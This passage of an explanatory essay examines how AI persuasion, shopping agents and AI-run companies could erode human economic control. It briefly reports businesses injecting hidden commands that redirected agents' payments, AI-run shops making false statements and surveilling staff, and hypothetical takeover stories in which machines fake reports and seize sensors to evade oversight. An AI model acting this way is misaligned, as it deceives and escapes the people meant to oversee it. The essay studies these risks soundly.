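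Covert influence looks far weaker. In a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. Opinions moved in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error that reaches down to zero. That is about the same as the effect of campaign advertisements on support for a candidate. A single open conversation had roughly ten times the effect. There was no clear evidence that small nudges added up to a larger covert effect as the weeks went by.

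This is probably the best evidence against the idea that everyday assistants will gradually reshape what people want, but it has two gaps. First, the chatbot was instructed to persuade but was not trained on the results, whereas the danger Carroll and colleagues describe comes from systems that try things on a great many people and keep whatever works. Second, a few people could have changed a lot without moving the average much. If 2 per cent of users had moved by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all, the average effect would have been 0.02 standard deviations, too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

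Both experiments measured opinions or donations, not general consumer tastes. It is hard to guess whether tastes would be easier or harder to change. People may defend a political belief more stubbornly than a preference for one brand of coffee, which would make tastes easier to change. But advertisers have been trying to shape tastes for more than a century, so a chatbot may have less room to change them further.

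## AI agents that choose and buy for people

A chatbot can recommend a coffee grinder, but an AI agent can also order it. This doesn't necessarily reduce human control, since people have long sent children to the shop with a list and paid brokers to find them insurance. Control depends on human-directed spending, meaning spending whose purpose a person sets when they could have chosen otherwise, regardless of who makes the purchase. But "a good coffee grinder" is a vague purpose, and whoever fills in the details gains some of the buyer's influence over what firms make.

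### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Maria asks an agent to find a good coffee grinder for under $100 and order it.

| Step | What Maria decides | What the agent or its provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | That she wants a grinder, and the most she will pay | What suggestions she sees before she types |
| Interpreting it | Anything she adds when the agent asks | Whether to ask, and what "good" means if she hasn't said |
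| Searching | Which shops to avoid, if she thinks of it | Which shops and products to look at |
| Ranking | Her pick from a shortlist, if she sees one | How to weigh price against ratings, noise or durability |
| Negotiating | Her price limit | What to offer, what to reveal about her and when to stop |
| Paying | How much authority to give in advance | When to use that authority |
| Learning from the result | Whether to keep the grinder, return it or complain | Which of those reactions counts as success next time |

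*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on how agents could affect markets, describes two ways interpretation can fail. Maria may be unable to state everything she cares about, or the agent may misread what she does state. Telling an agent which house to buy is much harder than telling it how to sell one, because a seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools and dozens of other things. The agent can help by asking questions, but its provider controls which ones it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats that choice as a possible way for commercial interests to steer purchases. For example, if the agent asks Maria about colour but never about noise, she may end up with a grinder that looks good but is loud.

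In the negotiation, her $100 limit is worth keeping secret, because a seller who learns it has little reason to accept $80.

Google and more than 60 other organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, have developed a payment system for AI agents that relies on cryptographically signed "Mandates" (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). A signature can prove that a shopper gave permission, but how much she decided depends on what she signed. If she approves one grinder at one price, she chooses the product. If she approves any grinder under $100, the agent chooses which one. If she approves $300 a month for whatever the kitchen needs, the agent may even decide that she needs a grinder, and her spending is still human-directed, but only barely.

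### Shoppers ask AI for advice but rarely let it pay

OpenAI introduced buying inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and Meta launched Muse, a free assistant that can shop, about a year later. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) tracks such purchases among the online merchants that use Forter's fraud checks. It counts orders in which an agent did everything from finding the product to paying for it, even if the shopper had to approve the purchase. Agents placed 197 times as many of these orders around Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026 as in the previous year's peak season. Muse placed about half of the recent orders, according to *美国黑五消费* (2026), an analysis of the American sales by the Chinese business site Huxiu. In more than 80 per cent of cases, the agent used the shop's ordinary web pages.

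This growth started from almost nothing. Huxiu puts the agents' share at 0.4 per cent of online transactions, while *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at one order in 6,150, or 0.016 per cent. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05 per cent of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier. In *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the head of Accenture's marketing arm said that agents made less than 1 per cent of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday and could reach 10 per cent the following year.

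Companies see different shops and count different things, so their estimates differ. Some of the figures are also inconsistent with each other. Huxiu puts the agents' share of spending at 0.2 per cent, half their share of transactions. But Forter found that the average agent order was worth $218, against $98 for direct purchases, which should make the agents' share of spending higher than their share of transactions. Still, every estimate is below 1 per cent.

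More people use AI to help them shop than trust it to buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trusted it to handle transactions. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, estimates that AI influenced nearly a quarter of spending between Thanksgiving and Cyber Monday, according to *AI influenced nearly $1 in $4 spent during Cyber Week* (Silberstein, 2026), though some of those shoppers would have bought the same thing anyway. Huxiu points out that paying online is already easy, and that shoppers spend most of their time working out what to buy. AI could therefore do much of the choosing without handling the payment, and the choice matters more for consumer sovereignty.

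### What an agent picks when told very little

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop to test how agents fill in a vague request (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*). The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, in categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. An AI model received a picture of the page and had to choose one product that would suit a typical person. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to separate the effect of each change from the quality of the product.

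They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product $j$ has a score $U_j$ and the agent picks it with probability

$$P_j = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

The score adds up the effects of position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. For a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10 per cent of the time, the estimated chances after a single change are:

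| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The same model gives the value of a label in money. Multiplying the price by $m$ changes the score by $\beta_{\text{price}} \ln m$, where $\beta_{\text{price}}$ is negative, so a label that adds $\beta_{\text{label}}$ offsets a price increase of up to

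$$m = e^{\beta_{\text{label}} / |\beta_{\text{price}}|}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4, the two numbers are 1.060 and −1.623, which gives $m = e^{0.653} \approx 1.92$. That model is equally likely to choose a lamp with the shop's "Overall Pick" label at $96 and the same lamp without the label at $50. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, but only a 17 per cent increase for Gemini. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce its effect.

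People also favour the top of the page, and the models' overall sensitivity to price was similar to that of human shoppers. The latest models almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand. So if Maria says she wants a black grinder for under $100, she will probably get one. Whatever she leaves out depends on the model's habits, which vary. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25 per cent of the time. No model ever picked certain brands of stapler. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and its purchases shifted substantially between products.

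If one update can do that, the exact numbers from 2025 are a poor guide to current agents. A newer audit, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), again found that agents favoured the first option they saw, choosing it in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials. But for models that respond to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price, so they would choose a slightly cheaper rival instead. It was worth 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80 per cent for two small models that largely ignored price. These results are hard to compare directly with those of Allouah and colleagues, whose shop used different layouts and products. Together, the two studies suggest that, depending on the model, position can be anything from a way to choose between near-equal offers to the main reason for a purchase.

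### When the seller has an agent too

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, selling either Mexican food or contractors' services. Each customer wanted particular items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customers' agents could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive offers and pay. A customer's gain from a purchase was

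$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price paid, $V$ is twice the average price of the items, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. For a meal that costs $20 on average, a customer who gets everything for $18 gains $22. If the restaurant turns out to have no outdoor seating, the customer loses the $18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool supplied the three best matches. The gains were smaller with a more realistic search. The leading companies' models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and never checks for the extras, so asking questions evidently helped.

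When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. If real agents behaved like this, a restaurant would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its food.

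Some of the simulated businesses cheated by adding false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to this, but hidden commands often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the cheating business. None of the customers' agents had an incentive to act against its customer, so these losses all came from incompetence, which better models may fix.

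### The case that agents strengthen consumers

Comparing prices and haggling take time, so people do less of both than they otherwise would. Economists count that time as a transaction cost, and Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that transaction costs are central to how people organise firms and markets. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could make many of these costs very small.

An invented example shows how much this could be worth. Suppose quotes for a repair are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and each quote costs $c$ in time and trouble. Someone who collects $n$ quotes and takes the lowest can expect a total cost of

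$$T(n) = 100 + \frac{100}{n+1} + cn$$

If each quote costs $5, a buyer should stop after three or four, for a total of $140 including the quotes. An agent that pays 5 cents a quote should collect 44, for a total of about $104. The whole range of prices would probably also fall, because a firm charging $180 depends on customers who stop looking early.

Agents could also bargain in ways that people rarely have the patience for. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating with many landlords at once in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. Someone who buys a house once a decade could get advice from an agent that draws on millions of past sales. Phone companies now profit from customers who choose the wrong contract because they misjudge how much they will use their phones. An agent could choose the right one. It could also read a social media feed and pass on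 only what its user wants to see, which would undo some of the damage done by ranking posts by engagement.

If agents consistently sent money to better products, firms would learn more about what people want and would earn less from persuading them to buy something else. More firms would find it worthwhile to make goods to order. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make commitments easier to enforce, which might help people escape collective traps. For example, each student at a university could tell an agent to close their TikTok account once most of the others had promised to close theirs. On this view, delegating to agents would give people more control over the economy than they have ever had.

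The gains from agents may be smaller than this. Price differences for the same product largely survived the internet, though many economists had predicted that it would eliminate them. Sellers can make prices harder to compare, and a seller that learns a customer's preferences can charge that customer more. Agents can also interfere with one another. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right candidate. The repair example also assumes that the agent compares its 44 quotes. If it accepts the first one, as the agents in Microsoft's market usually did, Maria will pay $150 on average, which is more than if she had telephoned for quotes herself.

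### Whose agent it is

The argument also needs the agent to be on the buyer's side. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for its user in any shop, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the shop or platform supplies, much as a bowling alley lends out shoes. The platform's agent is easy to use and may know the stock better, but it can steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. Most of the benefits to consumers depend on bring-your-own agents. For those to work, platforms must let them in, and people must be able to switch providers and take their preferences with them. Platforms already have reasons to refuse, because they pay to run the site while somebody else's agent takes the customer. (One of the paper's authors works at Amazon, though the paper speaks only for its authors.)

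Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover the cost of Muse with fees on the purchases Muse makes. Meta would then earn a fee if Maria bought a new grinder, but not if Muse told her how to mend the old one.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tests what a disloyal AI shopping assistant can do by having people choose an e-book from a real catalogue with either an assistant or a search page. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* summarises two such experiments, with 2,012 participants. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, and many more people chose them when an assistant actively promoted them than when they had ordinary placement in search results. But when offered a dollar in exchange for their book, people in the persuaded group were not significantly less likely to keep it. The assistant redirected demand without clearly leaving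 anyone worse off, though this may only be because most people did not much mind which e-book they got.

Allouah and colleagues' agents marked products down for a "Sponsored" label, so sellers' advertising may well become less effective. But a provider that takes money from a seller can put the promotion into the agent's instructions, where the buyer will never see a label. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, notes that users cannot tell whether an agent found the best offer or had an incentive to promote another one. Maria can judge the grinder she receives, but she cannot compare it with grinders she never saw. Competition between providers will therefore work poorly unless someone tests the agents independently or the law requires them to act in the buyer's interest.

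### How often people hand over too much

Even a loyal assistant might leave people less able to run their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over actions that ought to express their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars still decides where to go. By the same standard, people can harmlessly let an agent choose their toothpaste, but perhaps not write their love letters.

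Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Someone appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some of those people had sent messages that Claude drafted and later said "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice seldom return to tell the chatbot. The potential for harm was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

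Another language model classified the conversations, two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and hardly any of the evidence concerns shopping. Still, the results give little support to the idea that assistants already run many people's lives. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that trained shopping agents on approval might teach them to take over more decisions than people would want on reflection. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

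Sharma and colleagues connect this to gradual disempowerment through competition. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the joint work reflects their values less well, and this could happen without any single conversation looking alarming. Similarly, a million buyers could each be content with their grinder while together letting one model's tendencies determine which grinders sell.

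### What sellers would make for a machine customer

Allouah and colleagues also tested how sellers might respond. They gave a second AI model a product page and the sales figures, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The new description made no significant difference to the product's market share in three quarters of the tests, but it often made a large difference in the rest. One phone case gained 23.6 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer. The average gain was between about 3 and 6 points, depending on the buying model.

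The incentives to reword a product's page also apply to how the product is made. When GPT-4.1 was the buyer, a rating 0.1 points higher offset a 67 per cent increase in price. A manufacturer facing many such buyers would have a strong incentive to raise its rating. It might build a better grinder, as Shahidi and colleagues expect. Or it might spend more on features that impress people in the first week, when many of them write their reviews, and less on the parts that wear out in the third year. Suppliers of motors and steel would then adjust their production to the manufacturer's orders, just as coffee growers adjust theirs to the price of beans.

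Ratings already distort production, because human shoppers use them too. But human shoppers differ from one another, and a maker of quiet, ugly, long-lasting grinders can usually find enough customers who care more about noise and durability than looks. If most buyers used the same agent and told it only that they wanted "a good grinder", that maker could lose all of those buyers, even though many would have preferred its product. An update to the agent could then move sales from one factory to another even though no buyer had changed their mind.

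Shoppers can resist this by giving their agents specific instructions. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, an instruction to put price first made the agents much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's own recommendations. Maria could ask for a quiet grinder that will last ten years, but she would first have to work out that she wanted one, which is much of the effort that agents are supposed to save her.

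## Companies run by AI and the pressure to remove human managers

A company that makes coffee grinders has to decide which motors to buy, what to charge and whom to hire. Customers influence these decisions through what they buy, but people inside the company make them, using their own judgement. A product manager may refuse to approve a grinder that she expects to break in its third year, even if it would get excellent early reviews. If software replaced her, customers might keep buying as before, but one fewer person would have a say in what the company offered them.

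Several writers on AI think competition will push managers to replace themselves with AI, even though managers decide which software their company uses.

### Four incentives to hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues identify four incentives for companies to give AI more authority, starting with competitive pressure. They expect that AI will eventually make faster and better decisions than people about investments, suppliers and the use of resources. A company that kept strict human oversight would then be at a disadvantage and might not survive.

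Suppose a manager takes a day to approve each change of supplier, while a rival company's software takes a minute. The delay is worthwhile as long as the manager catches enough expensive mistakes. Once the software makes fewer mistakes than she does, her approval only slows the company down. People might still have good reasons to want a human to decide, but shoppers will rarely pay extra for that.

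AI is also much easier to copy than human skill. A good purchasing manager takes years to train and can't work in two factories at once. A company with equally good software can run a copy in every factory, day and night, for the cost of the computing, and can update all the copies together. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer companies that can grow this way over those that must first find and train people.

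Regulation and taxes also make people more expensive to employ. Employers have to respect minimum wages and safety standards, and governments collect income tax and social security contributions on wages. Kulveit and colleagues, writing in early 2025, saw few equivalent costs for AI. This difference can lead an employer to choose AI even when it does the work no better. If a clerk earns $20 an hour and costs the employer another $4 in contributions and paperwork, software that does the same work for $22 saves the employer $2 an hour, even though it costs more than the clerk's wage.

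The last incentive, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, takes effect before the technology is ready. A company that expects software to do its purchasing in five years has little reason to train young buyers now, and a student who expects the same will study something else. If the software turns out worse than expected, the company may have to use it anyway, because too few people know how to do the job.

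Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how strong these incentives are. The argument about competition also depends on AI working alone outperforming AI working with a manager. Where people still catch expensive mistakes, companies have a competitive reason to keep those people. So far the pressure looks fairly weak. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, companies estimated that AI raised their productivity by only 1.8 per cent in 2025, and few companies would go out of business without a gain that small.

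### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines where such pressure could lead if AI became much more capable. In his story, several technology companies sell "management assistants", which read a company's accounts, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle some quarrels between colleagues. Companies that hold back from adopting it fall behind, and it spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers at many levels, including some chief executives.

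Highly automated companies negotiate faster and complete more deals, so more and more of their trade is with one another. They include suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities, as well as a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form the production web, which produces everything it needs to keep operating. One of the companies develops an "engineer assistant" that can improve the management software, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

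Meanwhile, the web of companies sells people many goods very cheaply. To avoid waiting for banks, the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the payment records they relied on. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Courts offer little help, because competition law targets conduct that harms consumers, and these consumers are paying less than ever.

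People eventually agree that the companies are pursuing something other than human well-being. By then everyone depends on them for basic needs, and nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to please people, and do less and less for them. They use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, and humanity dies out.

For most of this story, the companies serve consumer demand extremely well. Their low prices attract customers and make it harder to argue for restraint. The ending is much less convincing than the beginning, because Critch explains in detail why companies would automate but says little about why they would keep expanding once expansion no longer benefited anyone.

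Critch then retells the story with some of the events changed:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that software takes over first | Management, then engineering | Engineering, then management | Management, then engineering |
| How the companies handle money | They abandon banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep their business |
| What governments do | Auditors lose track of payments | As in 1a | Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the rest relax theirs |
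| Ending | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. A fourth version, in which software organisations trade in a digital currency, ends the same way within a couple of years.

### A process that continues whoever takes each step

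Critch uses the retellings to introduce what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the walk is robust. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and it matters little who that is.

In the production web, competitive pressure to produce drives automation, because companies that automate less lose business to those that automate more. If one board refuses to replace its managers, its customers switch to a rival that has replaced its own. Managers may be replaced before or after engineers, and banks may automate or disappear, but in each version automation increases and human control declines.

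Making one company's AI safer, or closing the company, might therefore achieve little if the pressure on all the others remained. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else. Critch recommends two kinds of intervention and thinks both are probably necessary. One is to make sure that each AI system and company strongly prefers not to push people aside. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure itself and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He adds that some processes of this kind are good, such as the routines that keep unusually reliable organisations safe.

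The idea is useful, but the retellings are not evidence that the process is robust, because Critch wrote all the endings. Version 1c, for example, assumes that countries with strict rules must relax them or become insignificant. Critch himself mentions research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and that the effect differs between industries.

Two years later, Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, used the production web in a classification of the ways AI could harm a whole society. They sort harms by who is accountable. Most of their six types concern technology with identifiable makers, who may have misjudged its effects, ignored them or intended harm. The production web illustrates the remaining type, "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single group is mainly to blame. Critch and Russell trace it through four steps:

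1. AI spreads while it is helping the people who use it.
2. Competition leads institutions to automate their own work and to prefer dealing with other automated institutions.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop.
4. Once the automated companies can supply one another, neither production nor sales give them a reason to protect people.

No single company would be at fault, so Critch and Russell want institutions that can monitor how automated companies interact across the whole economy.

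### Christiano's objection

In the comments on Critch's story, Paul Christiano asked why these companies would maximise production if they were aligned with their shareholders. An aligned company would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so to benefit its owners. Christiano could not see when it would start using its resources against them. Competition explains why companies produce and invest a lot, but not what happens to the proceeds.

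Christiano also asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't tell its board what was going wrong. He argued that if food and oxygen were running out, aligned machines should work as hard to secure them as they do to supply factories with electricity. He concluded that the machines in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, meaning they know of actions that would be far better for their owners and don't take them. If instead the machines wanted to stop but couldn't agree on how, he thought Critch needed to explain why the bargaining had failed.

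Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly meets its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to hold fewer. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and competition law may discourage them from trying. In Critch's view, companies with no plan for their resources beyond acquiring more will tend to outcompete those with other goals, such as helping people have good relationships with their children.

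Christiano wrote that a system is a standard example of misalignment, not a mild or borderline case, if it keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

Carl Shulman objected on different grounds. The United States, its main allies and China had about two fifths of the world economy, and an even larger share of AI and computing. If their governments had AI advisers that didn't lie to them, they would hear about the approaching disaster, and only a handful would have to agree to stop it. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system.

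Much of the dispute was about what researchers should work on. Critch expected the big technology companies to put enormous effort into making AI do what they want, so he thought an extra researcher would achieve more by studying how AI systems and their owners could cooperate. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet. He also doubted that commercial incentives would be enough, because many customers would be satisfied with AI that only appeared to do a good job.

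### What growth does to a company that keeps people involved

Some simple arithmetic helps to show where the two sides differ. Suppose one company reinvests everything it earns, while another spends part of its profits or time on keeping people satisfied and informed, and therefore grows at only a fraction $f$ of the first company's rate. If they start at the same size, then by the time the first has doubled $n$ times, the second company's size relative to the first is

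$$2^{-(1-f)n}$$

After ten doublings, the first company is about a thousand times its original size, and the second compares with it as follows:

| Growth rate relative to the rival | Size relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| 99% | 93% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 3% |

Christiano believes that preserving human values costs very little, as in the top row. A company that pays out 1 per cent of its profits and reinvests the rest is still nearly as big as its rival after ten doublings, and by then its owners receive more than nine times its original annual profit every year. Critch's scenario requires a cost closer to the bottom row. He agrees that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thinks that companies which ignore human values gain a large advantage early on, while everyone is racing to automate.

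Both could be right, because paying shareholders is different from consulting them. Dividends might cost a company almost nothing, but it might lose most of its growth if it had to wait for a board of human directors to understand each decision. The owners would then become extremely rich but have hardly any say in what their companies did. This would be relative disempowerment, which requires much less than Critch's ending.

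To get from there to extinction, Critch has to assume that unsupervised machines will drift far from what their owners want, that slower companies will lose, and that governments will fail to act even when the danger is obvious. Christiano has to assume that researchers can build machines that keep trying to serve their owners when nobody is checking. He never claimed this would be easy, and he wanted people to work on it.

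Critch and Russell's version of the story better explains where an unwanted goal might come from. Their automated companies learn their aims by imitating human executives, and end up pursuing a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. Many real executives have built bigger companies than their shareholders needed, so software trained on their decisions might well do the same. But shareholders have ways of dealing with such executives, and those would also have to stop working for the story to happen.

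Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining another company they also own shares in. An AI that faithfully maximised the share price would do these things more effectively. This weakens Christiano's objection somewhat, because "aligned with shareholders" can mean raising the value of their shares or protecting their wellbeing, and only the second would stop a company from using up their drinking water.

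### Christiano's own story

Christiano published a similar story, "Another (outer) alignment failure story", in April 2021. In it, machines take over factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and then the design of new machines. Soon automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Human chief executives still decide how much to delegate, but they can discuss their companies only because AI assistants tell them what to say.

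Since nobody can follow the details, people judge the machines by results. They know that investments pay off and that consumers like the products. At first there are some embarrassing failures. An automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory conspires with its auditors to report false earnings. People respond by penalising any result that later turns out to be false, and by adding more cameras, sensors and auditors. This works for a long time, but eventually the machines guarantee good reports by taking control of the sensors and the data, and they stop anyone who tries to intervene.

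In both stories, companies automate because they would fall behind competitors if they waited, consumers enjoy the results, and no country feels able to stop alone. Critch's machines mostly do what their owners ask, and the losses build up through competition between them. In Christiano's story, by contrast, every machine tries to produce outcomes that people will approve of afterwards, whether or not that approval is deserved. His ending happens because approval is a poor proxy for good outcomes, so a machine that honestly described the danger could change it.

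Rohin Shah compared the stories and thought that each needed both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that solving either problem would make them much less plausible. That seems the most reasonable reading. Christiano expected alignment to be somewhat easier than in his story and society to be less competent, and he did not offer the story as a prediction.

### Shops with an AI in charge

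Real attempts to put AI in charge of a business have involved vending machines, a shop and a café. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, gave a version of Anthropic's model Claude control of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office (Anthropic, 2025, *Project Vend*). The model, called Claudius by the staff, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

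Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused to sell anything dangerous, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a cola that staff could get free from a fridge next to the shop. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount although they were nearly all of its customers, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and it once said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

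The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. It still thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because many of the faults looked fixable and an AI only has to match human performance at a lower cost.

By December 2025, with newer models and better tools, the business had expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic and Andon Labs also added an AI chief executive to impose discipline, which worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but on some nights the two systems exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". The chief executive also tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused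 them.

Anthropic thought the chief executive had many of its faults because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Because AI is so easy to copy, a company may use one copy to supervise another, and both may make the same mistakes.

People also had to keep the business out of legal trouble. Claudius and its boss were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The minimum wage applied to the security officer but not to Claudius, which is the gap in regulation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

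Andon Labs then went from one vending machine to AI-run stores and cafés in about a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). The best-known is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes with the work schedule and placed large orders the shop didn't need, including too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

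Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also sets the prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. This reverses the usual expectation that machines will do the routine work and leave the decisions to people. An entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna made false statements about the store, monitored its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. AI wrote the entry's summary, so some details may be wrong.

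In August, newspapers reported that Luna had dismissed a worker for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness but lost track of it. Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

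The shop is not a commercial success either. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers during a visit and was losing money fast. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for it except to promote Andon Labs. Business seems to have been better in Stockholm, where Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café's first two weeks, but curiosity about an AI-run café could easily attract enough customers to fill it for that long.

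These trials are better evidence of what AI can do than of what competition will make companies do. Andon Labs can keep an unprofitable shop open when an ordinary owner would close it, because it learns from the shop and gets publicity from it. Luna's choice of stock apparently didn't interest customers in San Francisco, who were free to ignore it. Claudius's results improved within a year, which is more relevant to the production web because companies will have a strong incentive to replace managers only once AI can run a business well.

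### Supervisors in ordinary companies

Large companies have moved much more cautiously. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance, retail, manufacturing and related industries, interviewing managers, workers and the developers of the AI tools. They found that work was shifting from doing tasks to overseeing machines that do them. One insurer, for example, planned to have field staff check information gathered by AI instead of searching through manuals themselves.

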